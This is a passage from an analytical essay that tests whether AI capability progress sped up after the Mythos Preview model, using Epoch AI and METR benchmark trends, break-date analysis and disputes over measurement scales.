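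Hindsight could distort the likelihood ratios more than any other part of the forecast. Someone impressed by the slope ratio of 4.3 in April might have thought the evidence favoured a lasting change. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that, with such a change, the length of task that AI completes half of the time would double every month from 87 hours in April and pass 11,000 hours by the end of the year, which is more than five years of full-time work. But the essay concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

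### What happened by September

Anthropic released its next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. It scored 161.29 on Anthropic's index, compared with 158.91 for Mythos Preview. A gain of 2.38 points in 63 days is 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old pace, so the answer to the forecaster's question was no. Anthropic describes the new model as lying on the trend since Claude 3 Opus, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". If faster research had begun to compound, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was, but it was about the same distance above.

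The match with the old pace is partly luck. The 95% intervals run from 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5 and from 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the pace between the models could have been anything up to about 44 points a year. The estimates probably share some error, because both models took many of the same tests. That would narrow the range, but the comparison still does not firmly rule out a pace of 20.

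The scores also change between editions. In April, readers of Anthropic's chart estimated Mythos Preview's score at about 161. In June, after Anthropic added new data and refitted everything, it was 158.9. Anyone who subtracted Mythos Preview's April score from Mythos 5's June score would have found almost no progress in two months.

METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. In the passage Anthropic reprints, METR calls the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", though the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

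Epoch AI's record shows the same thing. A line through the reasoning models that had set records by the end of April rises 14.0 points a year, and adding Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public, makes it 14.2. Fable 5 scored 162.5, half a point above the line, which answers Todd's question about the next big releases. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 both scored above a line through the models that came before Mythos Preview, but the gap was not growing. It was 2.3 points, or about two months of progress, for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 1.4 points, or about one month, for Fable 5 in June.

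As of 1 September, no model in Epoch's data had passed Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released in May, ranked between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic judges the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. A 12-week pause is not evidence of a slowdown, since 15 weeks passed between two records in the winter of 2024–2025.

Todd's first sign was harder to interpret. He expected Mythos Preview to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person about 6 hours. METR later measured about 3 hours on an early version of the model, which is half what he expected but triple the roughly 1 hour that Opus 4.6 had managed. Tripling takes 1.6 doublings. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the usual doubling time at three to four months, so two months should have brought about 0.6 of a doubling. On this measure,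 Mythos Preview was still three or four months ahead of the trend. This result therefore suggests a smaller jump than Todd expected, but it doesn't rule out a jump.

The clearest jump was in computer security, the skill that had worried Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen computer-security benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses. Reports of serious flaws surged at the organisations that used it, but spending on the search surged too. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms.

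The faster pace does not seem to have lasted here either. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at these tasks, and Anthropic reports that the 5.1 versions, released in September, met or exceeded Mythos 5. The jump was larger in computer security than in general capability, and a forecast on that narrower question should use its own table of cases.

### Disputes over the measurements

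All of these comparisons assume that researchers can tell when a trend changed, but break dates are less stable than they look on a chart. One analyst removed a random fifth of the record-setting models from METR's data, refitted two lines, and repeated this a few thousand times. The middle half of the break dates fell between February and May 2024, but in one run out of twenty the break came at the start of 2023 or earlier.

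A break in the spring of 2024 would also undermine the table of earlier jumps. The first reasoning models appeared that September, so they could not have caused a change that began months before. Epoch's scores are compatible with an earlier break, since the frontier rose at a rate of 11 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, with no reasoning model involved. Four months is a short period, though, and it followed the flat year after GPT-4, so some of that gain may have been catch-up. If the pace did pick up first, the table's only example of a jump that led to faster progress happened after progress had already sped up, and the cell for new methods is empty.

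A line with a bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, because the bend gives it more freedom. Epoch AI therefore tested how well each curve predicts models that were not used to fit it. The researchers took eight candidates, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error on the models of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated. Unlike leave-one-out testing, this method never uses later models to forecast earlier ones. The researchers also dropped individual models to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

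Progress sped up on three of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning and older models did best across the three, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch also warns that the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

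This is a careful test, but Epoch chose the categories after people had learned that reasoning models mattered, so a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have proposed that split. The test also could not have settled the question about Mythos Preview in April, when only one model was beyond the suspected break and there were no others to predict.

The scale itself is in dispute too. For its mathematics index, Epoch assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

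1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. With a set to 1, going from 27% to 50% correct is worth one unit of ability, and going from 50% to 88% is worth two. The capabilities index uses a similar curve. Another curve could rank the models in the same order and fit the scores about as well, but with different distances between them. A straight trend on one scale can then bend on the other. METR's task lengths already grow exponentially while the capabilities index rises in a straight line, and both describe largely the same models.

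We therefore can't say whether progress is accelerating until we choose a scale. A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by asking how early a model arrived, because the answer depends less on the size of a point on the scale. She can also predict the slope on a named index, as long as she does not present that as a prediction about intelligence.

Hard benchmarks are also scarce. Anthropic found that most of its tests were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of tests could have made the jump look larger or smaller. One of its programming tests had run on different processors at different times. When Anthropic reran it on a single kind of processor in June, Mythos Preview's result rose by 43%.

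Lastly, the records are not independent. Epoch's 13 record-setting reasoning models include o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which are stronger settings of o3 and GPT-5. Each added less than half a point. Without them, the slope is still 14.2 points a year, but it is estimated from 11 models.
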